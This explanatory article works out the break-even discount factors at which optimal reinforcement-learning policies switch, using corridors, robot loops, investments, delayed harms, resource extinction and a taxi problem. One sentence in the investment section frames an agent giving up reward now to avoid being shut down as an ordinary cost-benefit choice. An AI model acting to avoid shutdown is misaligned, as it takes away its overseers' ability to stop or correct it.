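# How the discount factor alone changes which behavior is optimal

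## What the discount factor does and how to find the point where the best choice changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total of numerical rewards. Rewards in this total are usually weighted by when they arrive. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away, about 3.5 at ten steps, and about 0.0003 at a hundred steps. With γ = 0.99, the same reward still counts as about 3.7 at a hundred steps. An agent is patient in this sense if its γ is near 1 and impatient if its γ is low.

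Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, remark that researchers typically treat the discount factor γ as a fixed part of the problem or as a setting to tune, with little thought for how it affects behavior. Two agents in the same environment with the same rewards can have opposite best courses of action only because their discount factors differ. In small problems, one can calculate the exact γ at which the best course changes.

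### A problem with one decision

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, includes an exercise with about the smallest MDP that offers a real choice. In the top state, the agent can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the step back to the top. Going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the step back. The agent then chooses again, and this repeats forever.

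A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Excluding policies that choose actions at random, this problem has two, always left and always right. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on, with the reward for the current action counted in full. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state. Nothing here is random, so the value equals the return. For a given reward and γ, an optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

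Always going left produces the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After two steps the agent is back at the top and faces the same future, discounted by γ². The value V therefore satisfies V = 1 + γ²V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ²). Always going right produces 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, and the same reasoning gives a value of 2γ/(1 − γ²).

| γ | Value of always left | Value of always right | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
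| 0 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | both |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 | right |

The other two states don't change the decision, because the agent has only one action in each, and both states are worth more when the top state is worth more.

### Two formulas and one equation

Almost every case of this kind needs only two formulas. A reward R after t steps is worth γ^t R, and a reward of r at every step forever, starting now, is worth r/(1 − γ). As before, the second formula comes from solving S = r + γS, where S is the value of the whole stream. *Markov Decision Processes 02* (2018), an introductory post on the mathspp blog, works through the case of +1 per step, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Together, the two formulas give a value of γ^t r/(1 − γ) for a stream that starts after t steps. At γ = 1 the endless sum has no finite value, so that setting makes sense only for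 tasks that end.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes γ as the time value of a reward, much like an interest rate, from γ as a chance of survival. On the survival reading, the process ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. A reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t because that is the probability that the agent is still there to collect it, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. The average number of steps the agent gets is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

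We can find where the best choice changes by writing the value of each course of action as a function of γ, setting the two functions equal, and solving for a γ between 0 and 1. The solution is the break-even discount factor. If the optimal policy changes as γ passes that value, the change is called a switch. In the left-or-right problem, the denominators cancel, leaving 1 = 2γ, so the switch is at γ = 0.5.

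The method works just as well when the two policies run through cycles of different lengths. In mathspp's *Markov Decision Processes 03* (2018) an agent alternates between being hungry and being thirsty. Eating when hungry pays 1 and drinking when thirsty pays 1, so the sensible policy is worth 1/(1 − γ) from either state. When hungry, however, the agent can eat compulsively instead. This costs 2 and leads to a third state in which a drink pays 5. The agent is then thirsty in the ordinary way, drinks for 1, and is hungry again. From the hungry state the compulsive policy yields −2, 5, 1 over and over, which is worth (−2 + 5γ + γ²)/(1 − γ³). Setting this equal to 1/(1 − γ) and multiplying both sides by 1 − γ³, which is (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ²), leaves

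−2 + 5γ + γ² = 1 + γ + γ²

and therefore γ = 3/4. An agent that starts out thirsty has the same break-even point. The post confirms the result with numbers, taking the two starting states as equally likely. At γ = 0.5 the sensible policy is worth 2 and the compulsive one about 1.14, at 0.75 both are worth 4, and at 0.9 the compulsive policy is ahead by about 12.1 to 10.

Solving for the γ at which two policies have equal value finds a switch only if no third policy beats both of them at that γ. A problem may have more than one switch. If it has finitely many states and actions, the number of switches is also finite, a known result that *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates.

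### What it means to hold the rewards fixed

These effects are independent of the task reward only in the sense that γ changes while the rewards stay fixed. The rewards still affect where the best choice switches. If going right gave a reward of 4 instead of 2, the equation would be 1 = 4γ and the switch would be at γ = 0.25. If going right gave a reward of 0.8, no γ between 0 and 1 would solve the equation, and going left would be best for every γ in that range.

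A change in the rewards can also undo a change in γ. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that for any reward function and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, one can construct a second reward function that has the same optimal policies at the second discount factor as the original had at the first. In the small example, going right is best at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.4. Raising the reward for going right from 2 to 3 makes it best again at γ = 0.4, because 0.4 × 3 is more than 1. Someone who sees an agent go right, but knows neither its rewards nor its γ, therefore cannot tell whether it is patient or has a larger reward on that side. The claim that γ changes the best behavior assumes that the rewards stay the same.

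Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive constant never changes which policy is best. If the constant is 100, the value of every policy is multiplied by 100, and the constant cancels from both sides of the break-even equation. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds for any transition probabilities. In the left-or-right problem, the discount factor at which the best choice changes therefore depends on the ratio of the rewards, 1 to 2, and not on their size. Multiplying by a negative constant would turn the best policy into the worst.

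If a task goes on forever, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy, so the discount factor at which the best choice changes stays the same. If a task can end, a policy that makes the episode last longer collects the constant more often, so adding it can change which policy is best.

### A different γ is not a change of mind

Each value of γ so far belonged to a separate agent, or to one agent set up differently before it began. Comparing their choices is different from watching one agent make a plan and later abandon it. An agent with a fixed γ keeps to its plan as long as its environment behaves as its model predicts.

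*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent must choose between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. With γ = 0.75, the two rewards are worth 42.2 and 34.8 from step 0, and 56.3 and 46.4 from step 1. Both values grow by the same factor, 1/0.75, so the smaller, earlier reward is still worth more. With γ = 0.95, the larger reward is worth more from both steps. The break-even value of γ is 100/110, or about 0.91, regardless of the step from which the rewards are valued.

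As each step passes, the weights on all remaining rewards are multiplied by the same positive constant, 1/γ, so the ranking of plans does not change. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found the same thing for a consumer who spreads spending over several years. With weights of the form k^t, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the consumer confirms the earlier plan. This property is called time consistency. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved more generally that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when its weights at each later date are a constant multiple of its original weights for the same rewards. If the weight depends only on how far away a reward is, only γ^t meets that condition.

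Hyperbolic discounting, which economists and psychologists use to describe people, does not meet this condition. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + κt), where κ sets how steeply the weight falls at first. With κ = 1, as Moghimi and colleagues point out, waiting one more step multiplies the weight by 1/2 when the reward is immediate, but by 10/11 when it is nine steps away. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. The formula with κ = 1 per day reproduces this. Thirty days ahead, the $110 is worth 3.44 and the $100 is worth 3.23; on day 30, they are worth 55 and 100. The preference switches when the $100 is nine days away, although κ has not changed. No single γ can produce this reversal, because a person with a γ above about 0.91 per day would prefer the $110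 throughout, and a person with a lower γ would prefer the $100 throughout.

A γ that changes over time can also cause a reversal. In Gan and colleagues' example, if the agent's γ falls from 0.95 to 0.75 after one step, the agent sets out for the reward of 110 and then switches to the reward of 100.

Inconsistency of this kind can leave an agent with nothing, as in an extreme example from Lattimore and Hutter. A single prize is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on toward 1. An agent that counts only the present step and the next one in full, and ignores everything after that, always prefers to wait one more step, so it never takes the prize. An agent with a constant γ takes the prize at the step it originally planned. That step depends on γ. At γ = 0.5 the best plan is to take the 1/2 immediately, while at γ = 0.9 it is to wait two steps for the 3/4.

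### What is optimal and what an agent learns

These calculations concern optimal policies, but trained agents often have suboptimal ones. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the optimal policy as an ideal that agents rarely reach in practice. Backgammon has about 10^20 states, and solving it exactly would have taken thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. The backgammon program TD-Gammon still played with exceptional skill, though it may have chosen badly in a large share of positions that never come up in games against experts.

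The discount factor affects how well an agent learns as well as which policy is optimal. According to Moghimi and colleagues, a γ close to 1 sharply increases the variance of the updates many agents learn from, which makes training slow and unstable, while discounting generally reduces the error and noise that come from distant rewards. A designer who raises γ past a break-even value may therefore see no change in behavior, because the agent has not yet learned what the distant reward is worth. Two trained agents with different discount factors may also behave differently even though the same policy is optimal for both, because one of them learned it less well.

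## A small reward soon or a larger one later

In the left-or-right problem, the optimal choice switches from a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 one step later as γ rises past 0.5. The same reasoning gives a rule for rewards of any size and any delay.

For a reward r now against a larger reward R after d steps, the two choices have equal value when r = γ^d R, which gives

γ = (r/R)^(1/d).

If the small reward is also delayed, d is the time between the two rewards. The table gives the break-even γ for three sizes of the later reward.

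| Delay d | R is 10% larger than r | R is twice r | R is ten times r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.871 | 0.631 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.933 | 0.794 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.955 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.977 |

The break-even value of γ approaches 1 as the delay grows, whatever the ratio of the rewards. For long delays, 1 − γ at the break-even point is close to ln(R/r)/d. An agent therefore waits for a doubled reward only if 1/(1 − γ) is more than about 1.44 times the delay. For a reward that is 10% larger, it must be more than about 10.5 times the delay. On the survival reading of γ, 1/(1 − γ) is the average number of steps the agent gets.

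We can also fix γ and ask how large the later reward must be to match the immediate one. Even at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away must be 2.7 times as large, and a reward 500 steps away must be about 150 times as large.

### A corridor with two exits

The rule needs a correction when waiting itself carries a penalty. *Discount factor influence to policy estimation analysis*, an exercise by Kostlivá, Straka and Švarný at the Czech Technical University, gives students the records of four episodes of a robot in an unknown grid world. The students use them to reconstruct a corridor of four cells, A, B, C and D. Leaving through A gives a reward of 10, and leaving through D gives 6. In B and C the robot can move left or right, every move works as intended, and every move gives a reward of −1.

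From C, the near exit is one move to the right. The robot receives −1 for the move and then 6 at the exit, for a value of −1 + 6γ. The far exit is two moves to the left, and going there is worth −1 − γ + 10γ². The two values are equal when 7γ = 10γ², so γ = 0 or γ = 0.7.

| γ | From C to the near exit | From C to the far exit | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | both |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | near |
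| 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | both |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 6.2 | far |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | far |

At γ = 0 the robot considers only the penalty for its next move, which is the same in both directions, so every action is equally good. Between 0 and 1, the optimal behavior changes only at γ = 0.7.

Applied to the exit rewards alone, the rule would give a break-even γ of 6/10, or 0.6. The extra move to the far exit raises it to 0.7. The first move costs 1 in either direction, so it drops out of the comparison. The near exit then gives 6, while the far exit costs another 1 and gives 10 one step later, so the two are equal when 6 = −1 + 10γ. With a cost of c per move, the break-even value is (6 + c)/10. It reaches 1 when c = 4, so at that cost or higher, no agent with γ below 1 walks from C to the far exit.

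In B the best action is left for every γ above 0, because the exit worth 10 is adjacent and C is worth less than 10 at any γ. *Sequences of Rewards*, a set of course notes, has a similar case with five cells, a to e, and an exit at each end. At γ = 1 the best move from b, c and d is toward a. At γ = 0.1 the best move from d is toward e instead, and the other two are unchanged. Cell b is closer to the better exit and c is equally far from both, so discounting does not change the best move from either. The worse exit is closer only from d, by two steps. If moves have zero reward, the two directions from d are equally good when γ is the square root of the ratio of the smaller exit reward to the larger.

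### A robot with two loops

An agent in these corridors chooses an exit only once. If it faced the same choice repeatedly, taking the small reward would have a second advantage, because the agent could start working toward its next reward sooner.

Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, adapts an example of this kind from Mahadevan. A robot starts in state 1 and chooses between a printer loop of five steps and a mail loop of ten. Each loop pays once, on the step that brings the robot back to state 1. The printer loop pays 5 and the mail loop 20, for averages of 1 and 2 per step. (The paper's description of its diagram gives the larger reward as 10, but the stated averages and the later experiment require 20.)

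The first printer reward arrives after four steps of discounting, and another follows every five steps, so the printer loop is worth 5γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵). The mail loop is worth 20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰). Since 1 − γ¹⁰ equals (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), setting the two values equal leaves

1 + γ⁵ = 4γ⁵

so γ⁵ = 1/3 and γ = 3^(−1/5), or about 0.803.

| γ | Printer loop forever | Mail loop forever | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
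| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.04 | printer |
| 0.75 | 2.07 | 1.59 | printer |
| 0.8 | 3.05 | 3.01 | printer |
| 0.9 | 8.01 | 11.90 | mail |
| 0.99 | 98.0 | 191.1 | mail |

Schneckenreither also gets 0.803, and reports in a footnote that Mahadevan's earlier version put the switch at 0.75. That figure can't be right for these loops and rewards, because the printer loop is still well ahead at 0.75. It may come from comparing only the first payments, since the one-time rule for 5 against 20 five steps later gives (5/20)^(1/5), or about 0.758. But the robot can complete two printer loops in the ten steps of one mail loop. The second printer loop pays 5 at the same moment as the mail loop pays 20, so waiting gains 15 rather than 20. With 5 and 15, the rule gives (5/15)^(1/5), which is the correct 0.803.

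### Why the impatient robot never changes loops

At γ = 0.8 the robot keeps choosing the printer loop. After 1,000 steps it has collected a total reward of 1,000, while a robot on the mail loop has collected 2,000, and the gap continues to grow.

We can see why from the first ten steps. At the start, the two printer rewards are worth 2.05 and 0.67, or 2.72 together, while the single mail reward is worth 2.68. After ten steps the robot is back in state 1 on either plan and faces the same choice, so the comparison comes out the same way. The robot never weighs the missing thousand as a single sum. Each time it chooses, rewards more than 50 steps away have a weight below 0.00002, and the larger mail reward is again ten steps off. Because γ is constant, the robot also never comes to prefer a different plan later.

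A decomposition that Schneckenreither takes from the theory of Markov decision processes shows why the better loop depends on γ. It splits a policy's value into the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, a bias that does not depend on γ and reflects how early or late rewards come, and a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1. From state 1, the bias is −2 for the printer loop and −9 for the mail loop, because both give their reward only at the end and the mail loop takes longer. At γ = 0.99, the average-reward terms are 100 for the printer loop and 200 for the mail loop, so a difference of 7 in bias hardly matters. At γ = 0.8, those terms are only 5 and 10. The bias and remainder together lower the printer loop's value by about 2 and the mail loop's by about 7, leaving the printer loop slightly ahead.

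A high enough γ therefore always favors the higher average, and a policy that is optimal for every γ near 1 is called Blackwell-optimal. The γ required depends on the problem. If both loops are ten times as long and give ten times the reward, the averages are still 1 and 2, but the break-even value rises to 3^(−1/50), or about 0.978. With loops a hundred times as long, it is about 0.998, so a robot with γ = 0.99 goes around the printer loop forever. For any γ below 1, long enough loops produce this result.

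### Whether impatience is a mistake

Schneckenreither regards the mail loop as the right answer. He ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error, on this problem with three discount factors. It settled on the mail loop at γ = 0.99 and on the printer loop at 0.8 and 0.5, and he says the last two runs failed to find the optimal policy. He argues that in almost all decision problems the aim is to do well over a long time, so the agent should first maximize its average reward.

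*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) describes a similar problem in tasks that never end. Common algorithms find different policies depending on the discount factor, and maximizing discounted value does not in general maximize average reward. To get the policy with the highest average, a designer has to raise γ past a critical point that varies by problem and that nobody can determine in advance. We could calculate it for the two loops only because we knew their lengths and rewards, which a learning agent normally has to discover.

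A starker case comes from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), where the agent minimizes costs. It starts at one end of a row of six cells, with a goal at the other end. It can walk to the goal, with costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps and nothing afterwards, or push against the wall at a cost of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, walking is optimal because its total cost is 15, while the cost of staying grows without limit. With discounting, staying costs 1/(1 − γ), which is less than the discounted cost of the walk whenever γ is below about 0.916. The optimal agent then never reaches the goal, even though it is only five steps away. The paper acknowledges that a careful choice of discount factor could prevent this.

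All three papers show that discounting can select a policy that does badly by another measure, but not that the agent has made an error. At γ = 0.8 the printer loop has the higher discounted value, which is what the robot was built to maximize. Schneckenreither writes that the value set for γ defines which policy the algorithm optimizes for. If the designer wanted the highest average reward, they chose the wrong γ, and a better learning algorithm would only find the printer loop faster. *Sequences of Rewards* puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the policy for γ = 0.1, but the quotation marks are unnecessary if we say what the policy is optimal for. The same notes also say that a low γ can suit a different measure of success.

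In some environments, the designer should choose the low γ. Suppose that before each new step the robot has a 20% chance of being sent back to state 1 and losing its unfinished loop. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses a process of this kind, with a reset probability of 1 − γ at each step. As in the survival reading, the expected reward between two resets equals the discounted return. Dividing it by the average time between resets gives a long-run average reward of 1 − γ times the discounted return. The printer loop averages 0.609 per step and the mail loop 0.601, so the policy that looked shortsighted has the higher average, even though this average is undiscounted. If the chance of a reset is 1%, the averages are 0.98 and 1.91, and the mail loop is better.

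So it matters whether γ stands for something in the environment. Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting problematic in environments that have no inherent notion of it. A robot that runs without interruption, and whose owner doesn't care when the mail arrives, is in such an environment, so γ = 0.8 poorly represents what the owner wants. If interruptions are common, or if early deliveries really are worth more, the same value may be accurate.

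Averages, though, ignore when rewards arrive. In another of Schneckenreither's examples, one policy yields 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other yields 0, 2, 0, 2. Both average 1 per step, but the first has a higher discounted value for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that earned nothing for a million steps and 2 per step from then on would also have an average of 2, the same as the mail loop. Schneckenreither's method handles the first case by comparing averages, then breaking ties with the bias and, after that, with a lower discount factor.

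If the designer knows how long the agent will run, both measures may be unsuitable. Kaelbling (1996) recommends a finite horizon in that case, where the agent maximizes its total reward over the remaining steps, and notes that the best policy may then change as the end approaches. With nine steps left, a robot in state 1 should take the printer loop, because the mail loop would give no reward before the run ends.

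General principles of rational choice don't determine the value of γ either. *Rethinking The Discount Factor In Reinforcement Learning* derives a form of discounting from seven axioms of rationality, but this discount factor can depend on the state and the action, and can exceed 1, provided there is discounting in the long run.

Raising a γ that is too low can also slow learning. In the two-loop experiment, Q-learning took about half a million steps to converge at γ = 0.8 and 10.3 million at γ = 0.99. Schneckenreither's own method, which learns the average reward separately, found the mail loop in 1 million steps. Average-reward methods are not always easy to use, however. Mahadevan (1996), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested an earlier one, R-learning. With careful tuning, it could outperform Q-learning in both of his test domains, but it was quite sensitive to how the agent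 explored and could get stuck repeating a suboptimal cycle.

Poor learning can also be mistaken for a wrong γ, as in Schneckenreither's next experiment. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid earns 4 per step on average wherever it moves, minus 1 if it bumps into the edge. It earns 10 at a goal cell, which then sends it to a random cell. The shortest path to the goal is best for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because the agent earns the usual 4 on the way and only gains by reaching the 10 sooner. Yet Q-learning earned about 3.4 per step at γ = 0.99 and at 0.999, out of a possible 5.2. At γ = 0.5 it earned about 3.0 and never reached the goal in the test runs.

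## Paying now for a gain later, and harm that comes late

The robot that chose the mail loop gave up small rewards to get a larger one. An investment asks for more, because the agent takes a loss at the start and the gain arrives in small amounts over many steps. Suppose the agent can pay c now and then receive an extra g at every step from the next one on. These gains are worth γg/(1 − γ), so paying is worthwhile when

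γg/(1 − γ) > c, or equivalently γ > c/(c + g).

With c = 10 and g = 1, the break-even discount factor is 10/11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.9 the gains are worth 9, so the optimal agent refuses, even though accepting would put it 100 ahead in undiscounted reward after 110 steps. The same gains are worth 19 at γ = 0.95 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so it accepts in both cases.

Economists usually express this as an interest rate. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, relate the discount factor γ to the interest rate per step ρ by γ(1 + ρ) = 1. Then γ/(1 − γ) equals 1/ρ, and the investment rule becomes g/c > ρ. Paying 10 for 1 per step returns 10% per step, so it breaks even at an interest rate of 10%, which corresponds to a γ of 10/11.

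There is only one break-even point because the later gains are worth more as γ rises, while the immediate loss stays the same. QuantEcon, which publishes open textbooks on economic modeling, plots the same effect for a firm with fluctuating profits, where a higher discount factor raises the firm's value in every state.

An agent that can invest at any step never has a reason to delay. Waiting k steps multiplies the investment's net value by γ^k, which shrinks a positive value and brings a negative one closer to zero without making it positive. The agent should therefore invest immediately if it is above the break-even point and never invest if it is below.

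The break-even point changes if the gain is temporary, starts late or may fail. The table compares several investments, most with a cost of 10 and a gain of 1 per step.

| Cost | Gain | Break-even γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 1 per step forever, from the next step | 0.909 |
| 10 now | 1 per step for 20 steps, from the next step | 0.928 |
| 1 per step for 10 steps, from now | 1 per step forever, from step 10 | 0.933 |
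| 10 now | 1 per step forever, from step 10 | 0.944 |
| 10 now | 1 per step from the next step, with a 5% chance of ending after each payment | 0.952 |
| 10 now | 1 per step for 10 steps, from the next step | none below 1 |

In the last row, the gains only equal the earlier losses, so any discounting makes the investment a net loss. The third row is a case of a general rule. If the agent loses k per step for m steps and then gains g per step forever, the break-even discount factor is (k/(k + g))^(1/m). A long period of training or construction therefore pushes the break-even discount factor toward 1, just as a long delay before a single reward does.

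The later gain can also be a loss that the agent prevents. A repair that costs 10 and saves 1 per step has the same break-even point as a machine that costs 10 and earns 1 per step. The same comparison applies when an agent can give up reward now to avoid being shut down.

### A gain now and a loss later

When the gain comes first and the loss comes later, the patient agent declines. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 now and causes a loss of 20 thirty steps later. The optimal agent accepts if 1 is more than 20γ^30, which is true when γ is below 20^(−1/30), or about 0.905. At γ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 0.85, so the action has a net value of 0.15. The discounted loss rises to 4.3 at γ = 0.95 and 14.8 at γ = 0.99.

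We can also ask how large a later loss must be to outweigh a gain of 1 now.

| γ | Loss 30 steps later | Loss 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23.6 | about 37,600 |
| 0.95 | 4.7 | 169 |
| 0.99 | 1.35 | 2.7 |

A designer could include the harm in the rewards at its full size and still get an agent that causes it. At γ = 0.9, a penalty a hundred steps away outweighs an immediate gain only if it is tens of thousands of times as large.

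The effect is more striking if the agent gets the same offer at every step. In a Markov decision process, the state must then include the losses still to come, since the next reward depends on them. Accepting one offer doesn't change the others. At γ = 0.9, each acceptance adds about 0.15 to the value at the moment of choice, so accepting every time is optimal. The agent receives 1 per step for the first 30 steps. After that, every step brings a loss of 20 along with the new gain of 1, so the agent receives −19 per step forever, while an agent that always refused would receive 0.

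At the start, this plan is worth about 1.5. Thirty steps later, continuing with it is worth −190. The agent still has no reason to stop accepting, because the losses for the next 30 steps are already fixed and the next offer is again worth 0.15.

The investment rule also applies to permanent damage. If an action gives a reward of 10 now but reduces reward by 1 at every later step, the optimal agent takes it when γ is below 10/11 and refuses it when γ is higher.

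### Taking a growing stock

An agent can also do lasting damage by using up something that would have grown. Suppose it has 100 units of fish or timber that grow 5% per step, and each unit it takes gives a reward of 1. Taking everything now gives 100, while waiting one step first gives a discounted reward of 105γ. The two are equal at γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952.

Below that value, taking everything now is better than any other plan, including taking a little at a time. One unit left to grow for t steps becomes 1.05^t units, whose discounted value is (1.05γ)^t. If 1.05γ is less than 1, this discounted value is largest at t = 0 for every unit in the stock.

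Another plan is to leave the 100 units in place and take the growth of 5 at each later step. The agent gives up a reward of 100 now to gain 5 per step, so the investment rule gives a break-even discount factor of 100/105, the same 0.952. At γ = 0.9, this plan is worth 45, compared with 100 for taking everything now. At γ = 0.99, it is worth 495.

The break-even value of 0.952 assumes that the stock grows 5% per step. If the stock grows 5% a year but the agent acts every month, the break-even value is 1.05^(−1/12), or about 0.996 per month. An agent with a γ of 0.99 therefore preserves the stock if γ applies per year, but takes all of it immediately if γ applies per month.

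If the discount factor is above the break-even value and the stock grows at a constant 5%, waiting one more step is always better. No date for taking the stock is therefore best, and an agent that waited forever would get nothing, so the problem has no optimal policy unless something limits the growth.

Real populations grow more slowly as they fill the available space. Suppose that if the agent leaves s units, the stock grows by 0.2s(1 − s/100) before the next step. A very small stock grows by almost 20%, and a stock of 100 doesn't grow at all. Leaving s units costs s now and makes s + 0.2s(1 − s/100) units available at the next step. The agent should keep adding to what it leaves until the last unit left grows at exactly the interest rate, which gives

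0.2 − 0.004s = ρ, or s = 50 − 250ρ.

Starting from a stock of 100, the optimal agent takes everything above s at once and then takes only the growth at each later step.

| γ | Taken at the start | Left to grow | Taken at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 4.99 |
| 0.95 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 4.65 |
| 0.9 | 77.8 | 22.2 | 3.46 |
| 0.85 | 94.1 | 5.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.833 or less | 100 | 0 | 0 |

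Because the agent can take any amount, the optimal policy changes gradually with γ instead of jumping at one value. Extinction is still optimal exactly when γ is at most 1/1.2, which means an interest rate of at least 20%, the fastest the population can grow.

### When profit maximization exterminates a species

Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, asked this question about harvested animals. Sinn (1982) recounts that both Clark and the economist Smith concluded that an optimal harvesting plan can end in extinction if the natural growth potential of the species is low enough relative to the interest rate. In the example above, the growth potential is 20%.

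Clark insisted that slow growth was not sufficient. He and his coauthor Munro set further conditions. Sinn singles out the one requiring the price of the harvested animal to exceed the cost of catching it even as the stock falls to zero. Smith had not stated a similar condition.

Suppose an animal sells for 10, and catching one costs 200/x when x animals are left. The cost is 2 with 100 animals left and 10 with 20 left, at which point the profit on the next animal is zero. Even at γ = 0, when the harvester gives no weight to the future, it stops at 20 because catching more would lose money immediately. Impatience therefore cannot cause extinction in this example.

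Costs that depend on the stock can also move the break-even discount factor when extinction is possible. Suppose a dense stock is so much cheaper to harvest that the profit from taking all of it is proportional to the square of its size. With growth of 5%, waiting one step multiplies that profit by 1.05² = 1.1025, so taking everything now is optimal only below γ = 1/1.1025, or about 0.907. An agent with γ = 0.93 would exterminate the stock if every unit were equally profitable, but would let it grow if denser stocks were cheaper to harvest in this way. Extinction is therefore not always optimal when the interest rate is slightly above the growth rate.

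According to Olson and Roy (1996), when the reward from a harvest does not depend on how much stock remains, the discount rate and the marginal growth rate mainly determine whether the stock is conserved or goes extinct. The form of the reward matters little. In the simplest case, a higher price for fish multiplies every reward by the same factor, so the optimal harvest plan stays the same.

Olson and Roy also describe stocks whose growth does not slow steadily as they get larger. Such a stock may have a critical size above which conservation is optimal and below which it may not be. Two owners with the same γ and the same species can then have opposite optimal policies because one starts with more animals.

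In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser let the benefit of a harvest depend nonlinearly on its size, so twice the catch need not bring twice the benefit. If the interest rate is above the species' growth potential, extinction is still optimal for small initial stocks, but it need not be for large ones.

Even a patient owner may find it optimal to harvest a species to extinction. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows this for a sole owner, who has no rivals racing to catch the same animals. If the population needs some minimum number to survive, extinction is optimal at any discount rate when the initial stock is small enough. A population already below the minimum will die out anyway, and waiting only leaves fewer animals to sell. If there is no such minimum, extinction is optimal for small enough stocks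 when the discount rate exceeds the growth potential.

### A taxi driver's choice of position

In the harvesting problems, the agent invests by leaving something in place. An agent can also invest by moving to a state from which it will earn more. *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (Howard, 1960) introduced the example of a taxi driver who serves three towns, A, B and C. The book also has a section on how sensitive the optimal policy is to the discount factor.

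Each time a passenger gets out, the taxi driver can cruise the streets looking for another or go to the nearest taxi stand and wait. The choice affects the expected income from the next trip and where that trip ends. Hordijk and colleagues use a version with these two actions. Bricker's teaching slides, *MDP* (2001), give the individual fares after expenses.

| Town | Action | Chance the trip ends in A, B, C | Fare if it ends in A, B, C | Average fare |
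|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cruise | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 10, 4, 8 | 8 |
| A | stand | 1/16, 3/4, 3/16 | 8, 2, 4 | 2.75 |
| B | cruise | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 14, –, 18 | 16 |
| B | stand | 1/16, 7/8, 1/16 | 8, 16, 8 | 15 |
| C | cruise | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 10, 2, 8 | 7 |
| C | stand | 1/8, 3/4, 1/8 | 6, 4, 2 | 4 |

B is by far the best town to start from, with an average fare of 16 for cruising and 15 for using the stand. A driver who cruises there always leaves on the next trip, while one who uses the stand has a 7/8 chance of finishing the trip in B again. In A and C, using the stand instead of cruising raises the chance of ending in B from 1/4 to 3/4, but it lowers the average fare by 5.25 in A and 3 in C.

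Howard's original problem has a third action in A and C, waiting for a radio call. It pays less than cruising in both towns and leads to B less often. It is not optimal at any γ, so leaving it out does not affect the results.

### The four optimal policies

At γ = 0, only the next fare counts, and the driver should cruise everywhere. Hordijk and colleagues find that the optimal policy changes three times as γ rises. The table also gives each policy's long-run results without discounting.

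| Range of γ | Where to use the stand | Share of trips that start in B | Average income per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | nowhere | 20% | 9.20 |
| 0.14 to 0.52 | B | 67% | 12.50 |
| 0.52 to 0.79 | B and C | 79% | 13.15 |
| 0.79 to 1 | A, B and C | 86% | 13.34 |

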